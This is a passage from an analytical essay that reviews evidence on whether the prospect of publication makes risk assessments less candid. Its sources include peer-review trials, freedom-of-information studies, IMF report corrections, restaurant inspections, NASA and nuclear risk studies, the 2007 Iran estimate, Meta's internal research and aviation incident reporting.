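### Peer reviewers whose reports might go online

Scientific peer review provides a more realistic test. A reviewer writes a frank assessment of a colleague's paper to help an editor decide whether to publish it. Reforms often both publish the reviews and reveal who wrote them, but *The present and future of peer review* (2025) separates these two changes.

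van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*, ran a randomised trial at the medical journal BMJ. After reviewers had agreed to take part, the journal told some of them that their signed report might appear on its website if it published the paper. The rest knew that only the paper's author and the journal would see theirs. In the end, the journal had reviews of 471 papers to compare.

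Two editors rated each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which group the reviewer was in. The average ratings differed by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17. The editors had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 0.4 points would matter, so an important effect on quality is unlikely, at least among the reviewers who took part.

Reviewers who might face a public audience spent an average of 182 minutes on the task, compared with 157 for the other reviewers. The possibility of an audience may have made them take more care without visibly improving their work, perhaps because they spent the extra time polishing their prose. The interval around the 25-minute difference runs from 3 to 47 minutes, so the true difference could be very small.

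The trial is less informative about whether the prospect of publication made reviewers more lenient. Reviewers in the group facing publication recommended acceptance for 62% of papers, compared with 57% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −5 to 13 percentage points, so a fairly large shift towards leniency remains possible. The quality scale did not directly measure how critical the reviews were.

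The trial compares a public audience with a smaller one, because reviewers in the control group also had to sign reports that the author would read. If reviewers soften their criticism mainly to avoid offending the author, both groups would have done so. Publication was also far from certain, since the journal posted the history of only 32 papers from the group of 225, and nothing for papers it rejected. A reviewer who expected a paper to be rejected therefore had little reason to worry about the public.

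Refusals are harder to interpret. Of the 1,039 reviewers the journal approached, 55% declined, but they did so before learning which group they would be in. The figure therefore can't be attributed to publication, and the researchers had no normal refusal rate to compare it with. Nobody withdrew after learning that their report might go online, but the people most worried about publication may have been among those who had already declined, which would leave a group less likely to change its behaviour. Groves (2010) reported in *Is open peer review the fairest system?* that only a handful of BMJ reviewers each year gave open review as their reason for declining. That is mildly reassuring, though reviewers may not always give their real reason.

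If a company lost its most cautious engineers in this way, the remaining memos might look about as good, and the company might not notice what it had lost. But salaried engineers cannot refuse an assignment as easily as volunteer reviewers can, so they may be more likely to stay and write less.

Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied publication on a larger scale. Five Elsevier journals began to publish the reviews of accepted papers, and told reviewers so when inviting them. The researchers examined 18,525 reviews written from 2010 to 2017, before and during the change. Reviewers could stay anonymous but could not opt out of publication.

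Bravo and colleagues found that publishing reviews had no significant effect on willingness to review after adjusting for the trend in acceptances. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but the decline seems to have started before the journals began publishing reviews, and acceptance also fell at comparable Elsevier journals that did not publish them. Average review time rose from 28 to 30 days, which was also not significant after adjustment. Recommendations and tone changed little overall.

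Reviewers who were not professors and had no doctorate were an exception, as they became more willing to review and made more favourable recommendations. This is a little like the newcomers on the FOMC, who dissented less relative to veterans, but the effect on reviewers was small and the researchers did not assign journals at random.

Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to publish their names, and those who did were noticeably more positive about the papers. They chose after finishing the review, so reviewers who had written positive reviews may have been more willing to sign. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) describes mixed evidence on whether signing itself changes what people write. In a randomised trial by Walsh and colleagues, signed reviews tended to be more courteous. Wolfram and colleagues found no appreciable difference in how much reviewers hedged. However, most of the 12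 reviewers surveyed by Felizardo and colleagues said they were more likely to write "bland and cautious" reviews when they were not anonymous.

The peer review studies suggest that publishing an assessment doesn't have to make it noticeably worse, particularly if its writers can stay anonymous. But reviewers, unlike a safety team, are not assessing their own employer.

### Experiments with more at stake

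As of December 2026, no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to give probability forecasts either in public or in private. The tournament is similar in subject matter, but all its main groups expected someone to judge them. Reviewers in the BMJ trial, which used a similar method, recommended whether to publish papers and did not estimate probabilities.

The stakes in the existing experiments were small. The Zurich students, for example, earned about 47 francs each. With more to lose, people might check their evidence more carefully, or they might shade their answers more. Tetlock and Kim found that importance and accountability had opposite effects on overconfidence, so raising the stakes would not necessarily strengthen the effects already observed.

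No lawyer edited the participants' work, and it could not help a competitor or become evidence in a lawsuit, although mock-jury studies have examined the legal risk. The experimenters chose the questions, so participants did not decide which risks to investigate. Reviewers who declined an invitation to review were the closest equivalent to a study that was never started.

Even the ten-month tournament was too short to show how a team behaves after journalists quote its last report or an accident makes its estimate look badly wrong.

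A company with a hundred similar plants could run a better experiment by telling half its safety teams, chosen at random, that it would publish their next assessments, and telling the rest that only managers would see theirs. If the two groups' plants were equally risky on average, a lower average risk estimate from the first group would suggest that expecting publication had changed what the teams believed or what they wrote.

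It would be safer to ask only some of the teams, again chosen at random, for a confidential estimate first, and check whether asking made a difference. Asking every team would show how much each one changed its estimate, but it might also make the teams stick to their figures and so hide the effect that the company wanted to measure. In Tetlock's experiment, people who had already committed themselves to an opinion mostly defended it.

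## Surveys and document studies of candour in public bodies

No company seems to have run such an experiment, but freedom of information laws have exposed whole civil services to possible publication by letting anyone request internal documents. An official writing a memo knows that outsiders might read it one day, but not whether anyone will request it or whether the law will let the department withhold it.

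### What British officials said

Several prime ministers have complained about Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. According to Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, David Cameron hinted that it was "furring up the arteries of government". Liz Truss claimed in her memoirs that it was making meetings impossible because campaigners kept requesting information about them.

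*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) is the main study of the Act's effects. The researchers interviewed officials, journalists and requesters, surveyed more requesters, and examined stories in the national media. They later wrote in Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* that they had looked hard for a chilling effect and found none. If anything, officials said the Act had made them take record-keeping more seriously.

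According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, the researchers concluded from interviews across central and local government that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself. This could happen if officials give their bluntest advice aloud. The minister would then make a well-informed decision, but a successor who read the file two years later might not learn what the risks were.

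An official who has stopped writing things down may not want to admit it in an interview. Worthy also said, in testimony posted by openparliament.ca, that the Act could explain only a very small part of any change because so many other things had affected government decisions over the previous decade.

Counting missing documents is no easier, because a researcher would have to know how many should exist. If a file contains no risk assessment, an official may have given one by phone, a clerk may have lost it, or nobody may have done one. A former Canadian deputy minister, also quoted on openparliament.ca, described government records scattered across more than 300 organisations, with some records in software from the 1970s and 1980s.

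The law can also keep candid notes out of the public record. According to a Council of Europe document, a note that a Swedish official makes solely to prepare a case, and that adds no new facts, is not normally an official document, but it becomes one if the official sends it out. A Swedish file could therefore look bland even though its author wrote a frank assessment in a note that was never sent.

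### The health service risk register

In one British dispute, officials made unusually specific predictions about how publication would affect a risk document. In November 2010 John Healey, the opposition's health spokesman, asked the Department of Health for its transition risk register, an internal list of what might go wrong during the government's reorganisation of the National Health Service in England. The department refused. A year later the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, ordered it to release the register, and the department appealed to a tribunal.

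Gus O'Donnell, who had recently retired as head of the civil service, told the tribunal that officials would be less candid if they expected others to read risk registers. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, later said he feared officials would leave out or play down controversial risks, add arguments for taking them, and soften the red, amber and green ratings that show how serious each risk is.

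The tribunal accepted that officials need some privacy to develop policy, but gave more weight to the public's interest in understanding such a large reorganisation. It was not persuaded that disclosure would do the damage officials feared. In March 2012 it ordered the department to release the transition register, but allowed it to withhold a separate strategic register. Parliament passed the reorganisation into law the same month. In May, Lansley used a ministerial veto to block the release, and the department published its own summary of the risks instead.

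The veto made it harder to find out who was right. Officials writing later registers knew that a tribunal might order publication but that a minister might stop it, so their expectations may not have changed much. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of registers from before and after the dispute. One would be useful because Lansley's predictions are easy to check. A researcher could count the red ratings and see whether projects that later went wrong received fewer of them after 2012, but would need access to registers that departments had kept confidential.

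O'Donnell has continued to worry about the Act. He later suggested that civil servants were "working on Brexit plans in their head" to avoid the Act, although *Disruptive or beneficial?* had found no sign of such behaviour. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act remained unsure how large the chilling effect was and left the law as it stood.

### Canadian files before and after 1983

Canada's Access to Information Act took effect in 1983. The National Archives held files from before and after that date, so a government task force asked its archivists to look for a change. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, reports that the archivists expected to find that the Act had damaged record-keeping, but found no good evidence of this in records from seven areas of government.

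Some of the comparisons were quite close. Canadian prime ministers visited Moscow in 1971 and 1993, and the foreign ministry kept the same kinds of files on both trips. There were at least as many files from the later trip, and their notes of conversations were just as detailed, even though diplomats had a secure telephone line to Ottawa by then. The archivists also read the files of 24 aircraft and 23 files on public works projects. The public works files contained embarrassing material, including a memo about pressing ahead with one phase of a project in Banff National Park because a pending environmental assessment might delay the next.

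The results for committee minutes are less reassuring. The minutes of a fisheries committee were considerably shorter in the 1980s and 1990s than in the two decades before, and those of an environmental advisory council were mostly shorter after 1985. Badgley and colleagues attribute this to administrative needs and the style of the minute-takers, because they found no direct evidence that the Act was responsible. But such evidence would be hard to find, because a minute-taker who leaves out an argument for fear of disclosure is unlikely to write down the reason.

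In 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with policy on the country's blood supply, decided to destroy the recordings and transcripts of its executive meetings so that nobody could obtain them under the Access to Information Act. The public learned of this at an inquiry in 1995 because the committee had recorded the decision. If its members had stopped taping their meetings instead, archivists might have found no evidence that they were avoiding disclosure.

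The choice of files also made a chilling effect less likely to appear. The archivists deliberately picked programmes that had changed little, and many of these had to keep good records whatever officials felt about disclosure. For example, the law required the transport ministry to keep its aircraft files, whereas officials have more choice about writing a memo on whether a policy might fail. The archives also keep only a small share of government records, and the older files are an imperfect substitute for private ones because most were due to become public after 30 years.

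Badgley and colleagues call their study preliminary, and mention its small sample, its tight deadline and the possible bias of one federal body examining others. In a commentary on the study, *Access Law and Lost Records*, Forsyth agrees that no substantial body of evidence shows a chilling effect, but adds that officials do use tactics to resist requests. The study makes a general collapse in record-keeping unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence on whether officials have become more guarded on the few questions where frankness matters most.

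### Country reports at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers better evidence, because it keeps the original and public versions of the same documents and has repeatedly surveyed the people who write them. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and regularly assesses the economies of all its members. A team led by a "mission chief" visits the country and writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. These internal reports assess the risks facing member countries, not the IMF's own, and the IMF kept them confidential for most of its history.

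The IMF began publishing some of its Article IV reports, which review member countries' economies, in a trial in 1999. By 2003 it was considering whether to presume a country's consent to publication unless the country objected. Most directors wanted more openness, but many others thought this policy would undermine candour, according to *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports* (2003). The IMF adopted the policy anyway, and published about 96% of country papers between 2014 and 2022.

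The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) describes two kinds of change that a country can request to a document. A correction fixes an error or an ambiguous passage. A deletion removes a passage from the public version only, so the Board still sees it. The rules allow deletion of information that could disturb markets, such as the outlook for a currency, or that would reveal a government's plans too early. Political embarrassment alone is not grounds for deletion.

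*Transparency Policy*, Mannathoko's background study for the IMF's evaluation office, collects what mission chiefs said about this system up to 2011. The last row of the table comes from IMF surveys for the 2024 review.

| Survey | What mission chiefs said |
|---|---|
| 2002 review | 70% thought publication did not impair frank discussion with countries, but half felt more pressure for corrections and deletions |
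| 2005 review | More than a quarter had withheld information or significantly diluted messages on important issues |
| 2008 review | 40% said the expectation of publication constrained them from presenting a candid report |
| 2009 review | More than a third felt constrained |
| 2011 review | Half felt constrained |
| 2024 review | 74% had felt no pressure from countries or directors' offices to water down messages, but 47% said the need for good relations could constrain candour |

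The rise from 40% to 50% between 2008 and 2011 may reflect the financial crisis, which gave staff more alarming things to report. The latest results look better, but they come from a different question. Good relations with a government would matter even if the IMF published nothing, so some of this pressure has little to do with publication.

Governments were more satisfied. In the 2008 survey, 92% of the governments that replied said the reports were appropriately candid, while 44% said they received franker messages separately. A finance ministry may well consider a report appropriately candid if it omits the harshest criticism. Only about a third of governments replied to the 2008 survey, and only 26 officials answered the 2002 one.

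Almost all the IMF mission chiefs surveyed in 2011 said they were largely or completely candid with governments, but many were less candid in their reports to the Board. An earlier evaluation of the IMF's advice on exchange rates found the same pattern. In several countries, staff and officials had discussed in detail whether to change the exchange-rate system, sometimes over several years and with confidential notes, but the reports contained little or nothing about it.

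So the government still gets the frank advice, but the Board, which is supposed to supervise the IMF's work, does not. It is as if the chemical company's safety team told the plant's manager about the 10% risk in person but described it as "low" in a memo to the company's directors.

Publication may also keep governments from raising some issues at all. Mannathoko reports that almost a third of governments, and half of those in large emerging economies, said that fear of public disclosure limited their willingness to discuss sensitive issues with the IMF or seek its advice. Almost none worried about disclosure to the IMF's own staff or Board. If a government doesn't mention that one of its banks is in trouble, the staff can't assess the risk, and comparing texts later won't reveal the omission.

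### Original and softened wording

For its 2009 review, the IMF's staff examined corrections to reports on 50 countries. About 20% of the reports contained corrections that changed the substance of a passage in a way the rules did not clearly allow. In one report, the description of a currency changed from "modestly undervalued" to "close to equilibrium". In another, the statement that the authorities had "missed" problems in financial regulation was changed to say that they "did not recognize" or "underestimated" them. Corrections also replaced "political constraints" with "constraints faced by the authorities" and deleted a remark about public disenchantment with a government.

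Most of these changes are small, and a careful reader might reach the same conclusion from either version. Deletions of unlikely but serious risks are more worrying. During the financial crisis, the IMF let a few countries remove descriptions of bad scenarios from the public version, although staff had clearly labelled them as improbable. After one such deletion, people publicly asked why the report did not seem to discuss an adverse scenario, unaware that staff had discussed one in the deleted text.

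In a sample of 30 heavily corrected reports, those on influential countries with their own director on the IMF's Board averaged seven corrections that did not clearly fit the rules, compared with one for other countries. The IMF had no good records of the requests for corrections it had refused, so it could not tell whether the influential countries asked for more or were harder to turn down.

Later figures suggest that papers on advanced economies are corrected more often in large part because their governments request more changes. Between 2014 and 2022, the IMF approved similar shares of requests from advanced economies and low-income countries, but 88% of papers on advanced economies contained corrections, compared with 37% of those on low-income countries. Most corrections fixed factual errors or ambiguities, so a high number does not by itself show that papers were softened.

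Deletions became more common when the risks were greatest and outsiders probably had most use for the information. They affected about 10% of published reports before the financial crisis and 21% between 2009 and 2012, according to the IMF's *2013 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2013). Much of the increase concerned banks and other financial firms. The share fell to about 12% between 2014 and 2022. The IMF also wrote more about the financial sector during the crisis, so some of the extra deletions may reflect the extra material.

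IMF staff nevertheless concluded in a 2009 review that the expectation of publication did not seem to have much effect on candour in reports to the Board, partly because countries could have sensitive material deleted later. This is hard to reconcile with the review's own survey, in which more than a third of mission chiefs felt constrained. One commented that "knowing authorities never publish allowed for a candid staff report".

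Both could be right about different kinds of material. A mission chief can safely tell the Board that a currency is overvalued, because the passage will probably not reach the public. Criticism that is merely embarrassing lacks that protection, so the chief may soften it in the first draft to avoid an argument. In the 2002 survey, staff reported playing down sensitive issues to avoid time-consuming requests for changes. Strict limits on redaction, which stop governments from censoring the finished report, may therefore encourage staff to censor themselves as they write it.

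Comparing the original and public texts misses this kind of self-censorship. For the 2002 review, the IMF instead compared 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones and found little difference in whether they covered sensitive issues. But it did not examine how they covered them, so half a sentence on weak banks would have counted the same as a three-page analysis. The countries had also chosen whether to publish, and those that agreed may have had less to hide.

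The surveys reveal self-censorship that does not show in the texts, but they measure it poorly. A mission chief who felt "constrained" might have changed one adjective or dropped a warning about a banking crisis. The 2005 survey is the most informative because its questions were about what people had done rather than how they felt. More than a quarter of the 73 mission chiefs who answered said they had withheld information or seriously diluted it. They had little to gain by admitting this unless they wanted the IMF to publish less.

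The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) tells staff that a country's plans to publish should not affect how candid or thorough they are. Staff may not negotiate a report with the country or, with a few exceptions, show it any part of a draft. These rules make it harder for a government to edit the report before the Board sees it, but they can't stop a mission chief from anticipating the government's comments.

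### Inspection scores near a public threshold

When assessors produce many scores, a researcher can look for shading without having private versions to compare or an admission from the assessors. Daniel Ho did this in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten US jurisdictions. In New York, inspectors give points for each violation, and the total determines the letter grade displayed in the restaurant's window. A score of 13 or lower earns an A, while 14 earns a B.

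Inspection scores bunched just inside the range for an A. A restaurant with 14 points is barely dirtier than one with 13, so if inspectors ignored the grade, the two scores should be about equally common, apart from the effect of how many points each violation carries. In San Diego, almost every restaurant received an A, so the grade gave diners very little information.

The bunching seems more likely to come from inspectors who reached 14 and sometimes overlooked a minor problem, perhaps out of kindness or to avoid a dispute. Restaurants can cause some of it by cleaning just enough to earn the top grade, but they cannot easily aim for exactly 13 because they do not know which violations an inspector will notice. Ho also found that a New York restaurant's score on one inspection poorly predicted its score on the next, which gives inspectors a lot of freedom to choose a convenient score.

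The bunching shows that a threshold with consequences can distort scores, but not that publication alone does. An inspector might be just as lenient if 14 points led to a confidential fine. The chemical company could have the same problem with its private memos if its managers shut any plant with a reported risk above 8%. Across a hundred plants, many estimates at 7% or 8% and very few at 9% would be a warning sign.

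## Case histories of risk studies stopped, softened or left unwritten

When an organisation stops a risk study, the evidence usually comes from people who were there or from papers that surfaced years later, and there is often another plausible explanation for the decision. Researchers can detect restaurant inspectors shading their scores from the pattern across thousands of inspections, but a stopped study leaves no such pattern.

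### Apollo's chance of success

Early in the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of successfully landing a man on the Moon was below 5%. According to a 1989 magazine article by Bell and Esch, NASA's administrator felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and disbanded the risk assessment effort.

Jones (2019), who works at NASA, argues in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that the agency gave up numerical risk analysis to protect public support for Apollo, and so designed the Space Shuttle without it. The Shuttle carried its crew beside the fuel tanks instead of above them and had no escape system for launch. Jones traces the fatal losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to those choices.

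NASA still did some numerical work on Apollo's reliability. The *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives goals for the landing mission of 0.90 for mission success and 0.999 for crew safety. It also shows that the programme was not on course to meet them. NASA and its contractors had set a reliability target for each part of the rocket and spacecraft, and together these targets implied a 0.73 chance of success and a 0.96 chance that the crew would survive. The implied 4% chance of losing the crew was 40 times what the goal allowed. The programme's own specification was also inconsistent, because its targets for the six main parts multiply to only about 0.80.

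These were targets, not predictions, but NASA planned to include predictions for the landing mission in the next quarterly report. Two years later, *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program* (White and Hock, 1967) described prediction work as still under way and useful to designers. If an administrator did stop any of this work, it was probably a particular estimate for the whole mission.

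There may also have been a good technical reason to stop it. Unlike the later paper, Jones (2015) writes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that NASA played down this kind of analysis because the analysts had used pessimistic failure rates and got a wrongly low chance of success. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The odds of exactly six successes would be about one in ten million if each mission had a 5% chance, and 29% if each had a 73% chance. The early estimate may have been closer to the truth for the spacecraft as first designed, since engineers worked hard to reduce the risk, especially after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967.

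NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* (2002) introduces the story with "Legend has it", and that caution seems warranted. The administrator may well have feared bad publicity, but an article written two decades after the first landing is weak evidence that this fear shaped the Shuttle.

NASA also had risk figures for the Shuttle and overruled them. Jones describes a contractor's study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. The NASA sponsor instead assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". After Challenger, a full analysis put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per launch, and over the whole programme NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 launches. The Shuttle had to look cheap and safe to the people paying for it, which was motive enough to replace an inconvenient number in an internal study, even without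 the threat of publication.

### An unpublished reactor study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study estimating that the worst accident it considered credible at a large reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. In 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had done the original work, for an update. Reactors were becoming much larger, and Congress would soon decide whether to renew a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents.

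The new figures were far worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts them at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The commission never published the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the responsible congressional committee that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 study had suggested, but did not give the numbers. The working papers came out in 1973, after critics of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

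The timing makes it plausible that the commission was protecting the industry, but the study also had a serious weakness. It estimated the consequences of an accident but not its probability, so better safety systems could make a disaster much less likely without changing the study's death toll. A reader who saw the toll rise thirteenfold might reasonably, and perhaps wrongly, conclude that reactors had become thirteen times as dangerous. This weakness helps explain the commission's reluctance to publish, but it does less to justify eight years of silence, because the commission could have published the figures with a warning about how to read them.

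The commission's staff had the figures and could use them, but residents near planned reactors could not because the figures had not been published.

The government's next major study did estimate probabilities, and it drew heavy criticism after it was published in 1975. A review panel concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators credited the 1975 study with identifying small coolant leaks, the kind of accident that had just happened, as the main threat. The regulator had paid too little attention to that finding.

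### The Iran estimate

In 2007 US intelligence agencies wrote an assessment for officials, and the president published its main conclusions a few days later. This gave the public an unusual look at a text the agencies had decided to keep secret.

The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the agencies. In October 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, adopted a policy of keeping the key judgements of such estimates classified. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), the agency heads met on 27 November and decided not to release this one. President Bush overruled them that weekend, partly because he expected a leak, and the key judgements, three pages of a 140-page analysis, were published on 3 December. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that McConnell's policy had lasted little more than a month.

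The estimate's first sentence said, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. This was a sensible opening for officials who knew the subject, because it told them what had changed since the last estimate in 2005. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons programme" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was the main target of international sanctions and would largely determine how soon Iran could build a bomb.

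Most of the public debate ignored the footnote. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush said that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. The estimate had concluded that Iran stopped because of international pressure, and publishing it weakened that pressure.

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, told Treverton that the key judgements would have been "written very differently" if they had been meant for the public from the start. By December it was too late to rewrite them, because Congress already had the classified version and any difference in the public one would have looked like manipulation. The administration had particular reason to worry because in 2002 it had released a public paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the caveats in the classified estimate.

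Treverton thinks the analysts should have assumed that the text would become public and opened with a clear warning about what it did not cover. They could have made it harder to misread this way without softening their conclusion or changing their confidence in it.

McConnell had already said that he did not want young analysts to write with a public debate in mind, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker*. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, argues in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* for delaying the release of most assessments and protecting the identities of their authors, some of whom critics had attacked personally.

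The key judgements are an imperfect example of private writing, though. Congress had originally required an unclassified summary with the estimate (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), and Fingar recalled worrying about a leak. The authors still wrote a stark opening sentence, so a moderate chance of exposure apparently did not make them cautious. Hadley also had a reason to blame the wording, because the estimate had undercut the policy he was defending.

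### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following month, then had to decide how to handle research that might lead to similar coverage.

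Almost at once, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told senior colleagues in an email that the episode had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. The email, which became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, also observed that Apple did not seem to study such things. His remarks come close to the model of not looking, in which a company avoids a study because publishing the result would do it too much harm, but they show only that he considered a change.

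A group of current and former employees told Congress that Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, such as children and harassment, within weeks of the leaks. According to their documents, which The Washington Post reported on in September 2025, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual reality products, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had ordered researchers to delete evidence that a child had received sexual propositions in virtual reality.

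Meta replied that the employees had picked a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The 180 approved studies show that research did not stop completely, but lawyers could still have removed the most important question from each one. The numbers of proposals they rejected or rewrote, and whether those numbers rose after the leaks, would be more useful evidence. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold some communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers about their findings. The judge relied on an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.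 The ruling gives the employees' account some support from outside their group, though it concerned access to evidence and did not decide whether the company had acted wrongly.

Project Mercury, another widely reported example, fits the story less well because Meta ended it in 2020, before the 2021 leaks. According to a court filing by US school districts that became public in November 2025, the study, which Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta did not publish the result. The company says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it, but the filing quotes employees who thought the finding was sound. Meta already had commercial and legal reasons to dislike such a finding, and some of the later restrictions might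 have come without Haugen's leaks.

### Why a company might fear its own analysis

A company that studies a danger and decides not to remove it creates evidence for anyone who later sues. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The company had weighed the risk of fires against the cost of changing the design, and in a 1973 memo one of its engineers had estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost about $2.40 per car.

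Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish companies for this kind of analysis. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered an accident caused by a car's design. The descriptions they read varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. People were more likely to award punitive damages when it had done so. Even a sound comparison of costs and benefits, of the kind government agencies make before setting safety rules, did not protect the company.

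Such an analysis assigns a monetary value to preventing a death. Jurors who saw a higher value also awarded larger sums, even though a higher value justifies more spending on safety. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen. If one carmaker values preventing a death at $1 million and another at $5 million, the second would install many safety features that the first would reject, but a jury might punish it more after a fatal accident because of its higher figure.

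Jurors may have been punishing companies for knowingly selling a dangerous car, which is more reasonable than punishing them for analyzing the risk. A company that has calculated how many people a defect will kill knows more about the harm than one that never asked. Many people think that knowingly accepting a death is worse than failing to foresee one, and the law on punitive damages often makes a similar distinction. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, did not find the result surprising after the Ford Pinto scandal, in which Ford was said to have rejected an $11 safety improvement after comparing costs and benefits. Whichever explanation is right, a company that might decide to leave a risk in place has the same incentive to avoid putting its analysis in writing.

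The experiment probably exaggerates that incentive. Its participants read a short description and did not deliberate with other jurors. In a real trial, the victim's lawyer could accuse a company with no risk analysis of deliberately avoiding the question, which might anger a jury even more. In later experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the amounts depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, also by Viscusi, reports that state judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages. All these results come from the same researcher and concern what happens after a court has seen an analysis. They do not measure how many companies avoid doing one.

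### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots, who had good reason not to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

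The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme that promised limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then send back the strip as proof of filing, remove anything that could identify the person, and add many of the accounts to a public database.

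The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it still records the violation but waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the past five years. This gives people a reason to report without protecting those who break the rules deliberately.

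By the late 2010s the system was receiving about 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to say how many were filed because of the protection, since air traffic grew over the same decades and filing a report became easier. NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own errors, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. The air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the aviation safety guide *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Most of the increase came from counting more kinds of incident. But reports of aircraft flying too close together,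 which controllers had to file under both systems, also rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Such incidents are unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been hiding most of them before the law changed.

The chemical company could copy much of this. Its engineers could report near misses to an outside body, which would remove their names and publish what they had learned. Other plants could then benefit without managers finding out who had complained.

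Protection like that given to aviation reports would be less likely to get a reluctant company to commission a study. Aviation reporting protects individuals who already know something, and most reports describe a single event rather than conclude that a whole plant is too dangerous. A company would also want protection from lawsuits, which is much harder to justify. If courts could not see General Motors' analysis, the company's engineers might write more frankly, but burned passengers would lose evidence that the company had known about the danger.

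### How far famous cases generalise

People remember these cases because something leaked, went wrong or ended up in court. They would not remember a study that a manager quietly cancelled in 1985 if no accident followed, or the thousands of frank risk assessments that caused no trouble. If historians knew of five cancelled studies, and one in ten such cancellations ever came to light, there would have been about 50 in total. But historians couldn't tell from the five known cases whether 200 studies had been proposed or 20,000.

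Hindsight also makes some decisions seem more important than they were. If Challenger and Columbia had landed safely, few people would care whether an Apollo administrator had once objected to a risk estimate.

Cases are better at showing how exposure can affect an assessment, especially when a document from the time records the reason. Zuckerberg's email is stronger evidence of what he thought in 2021 than Bell and Esch's story is of what an administrator thought in the 1960s. But lawyers suing Meta chose which emails to put in their filings, and they had no reason to include those in which executives defended the research.

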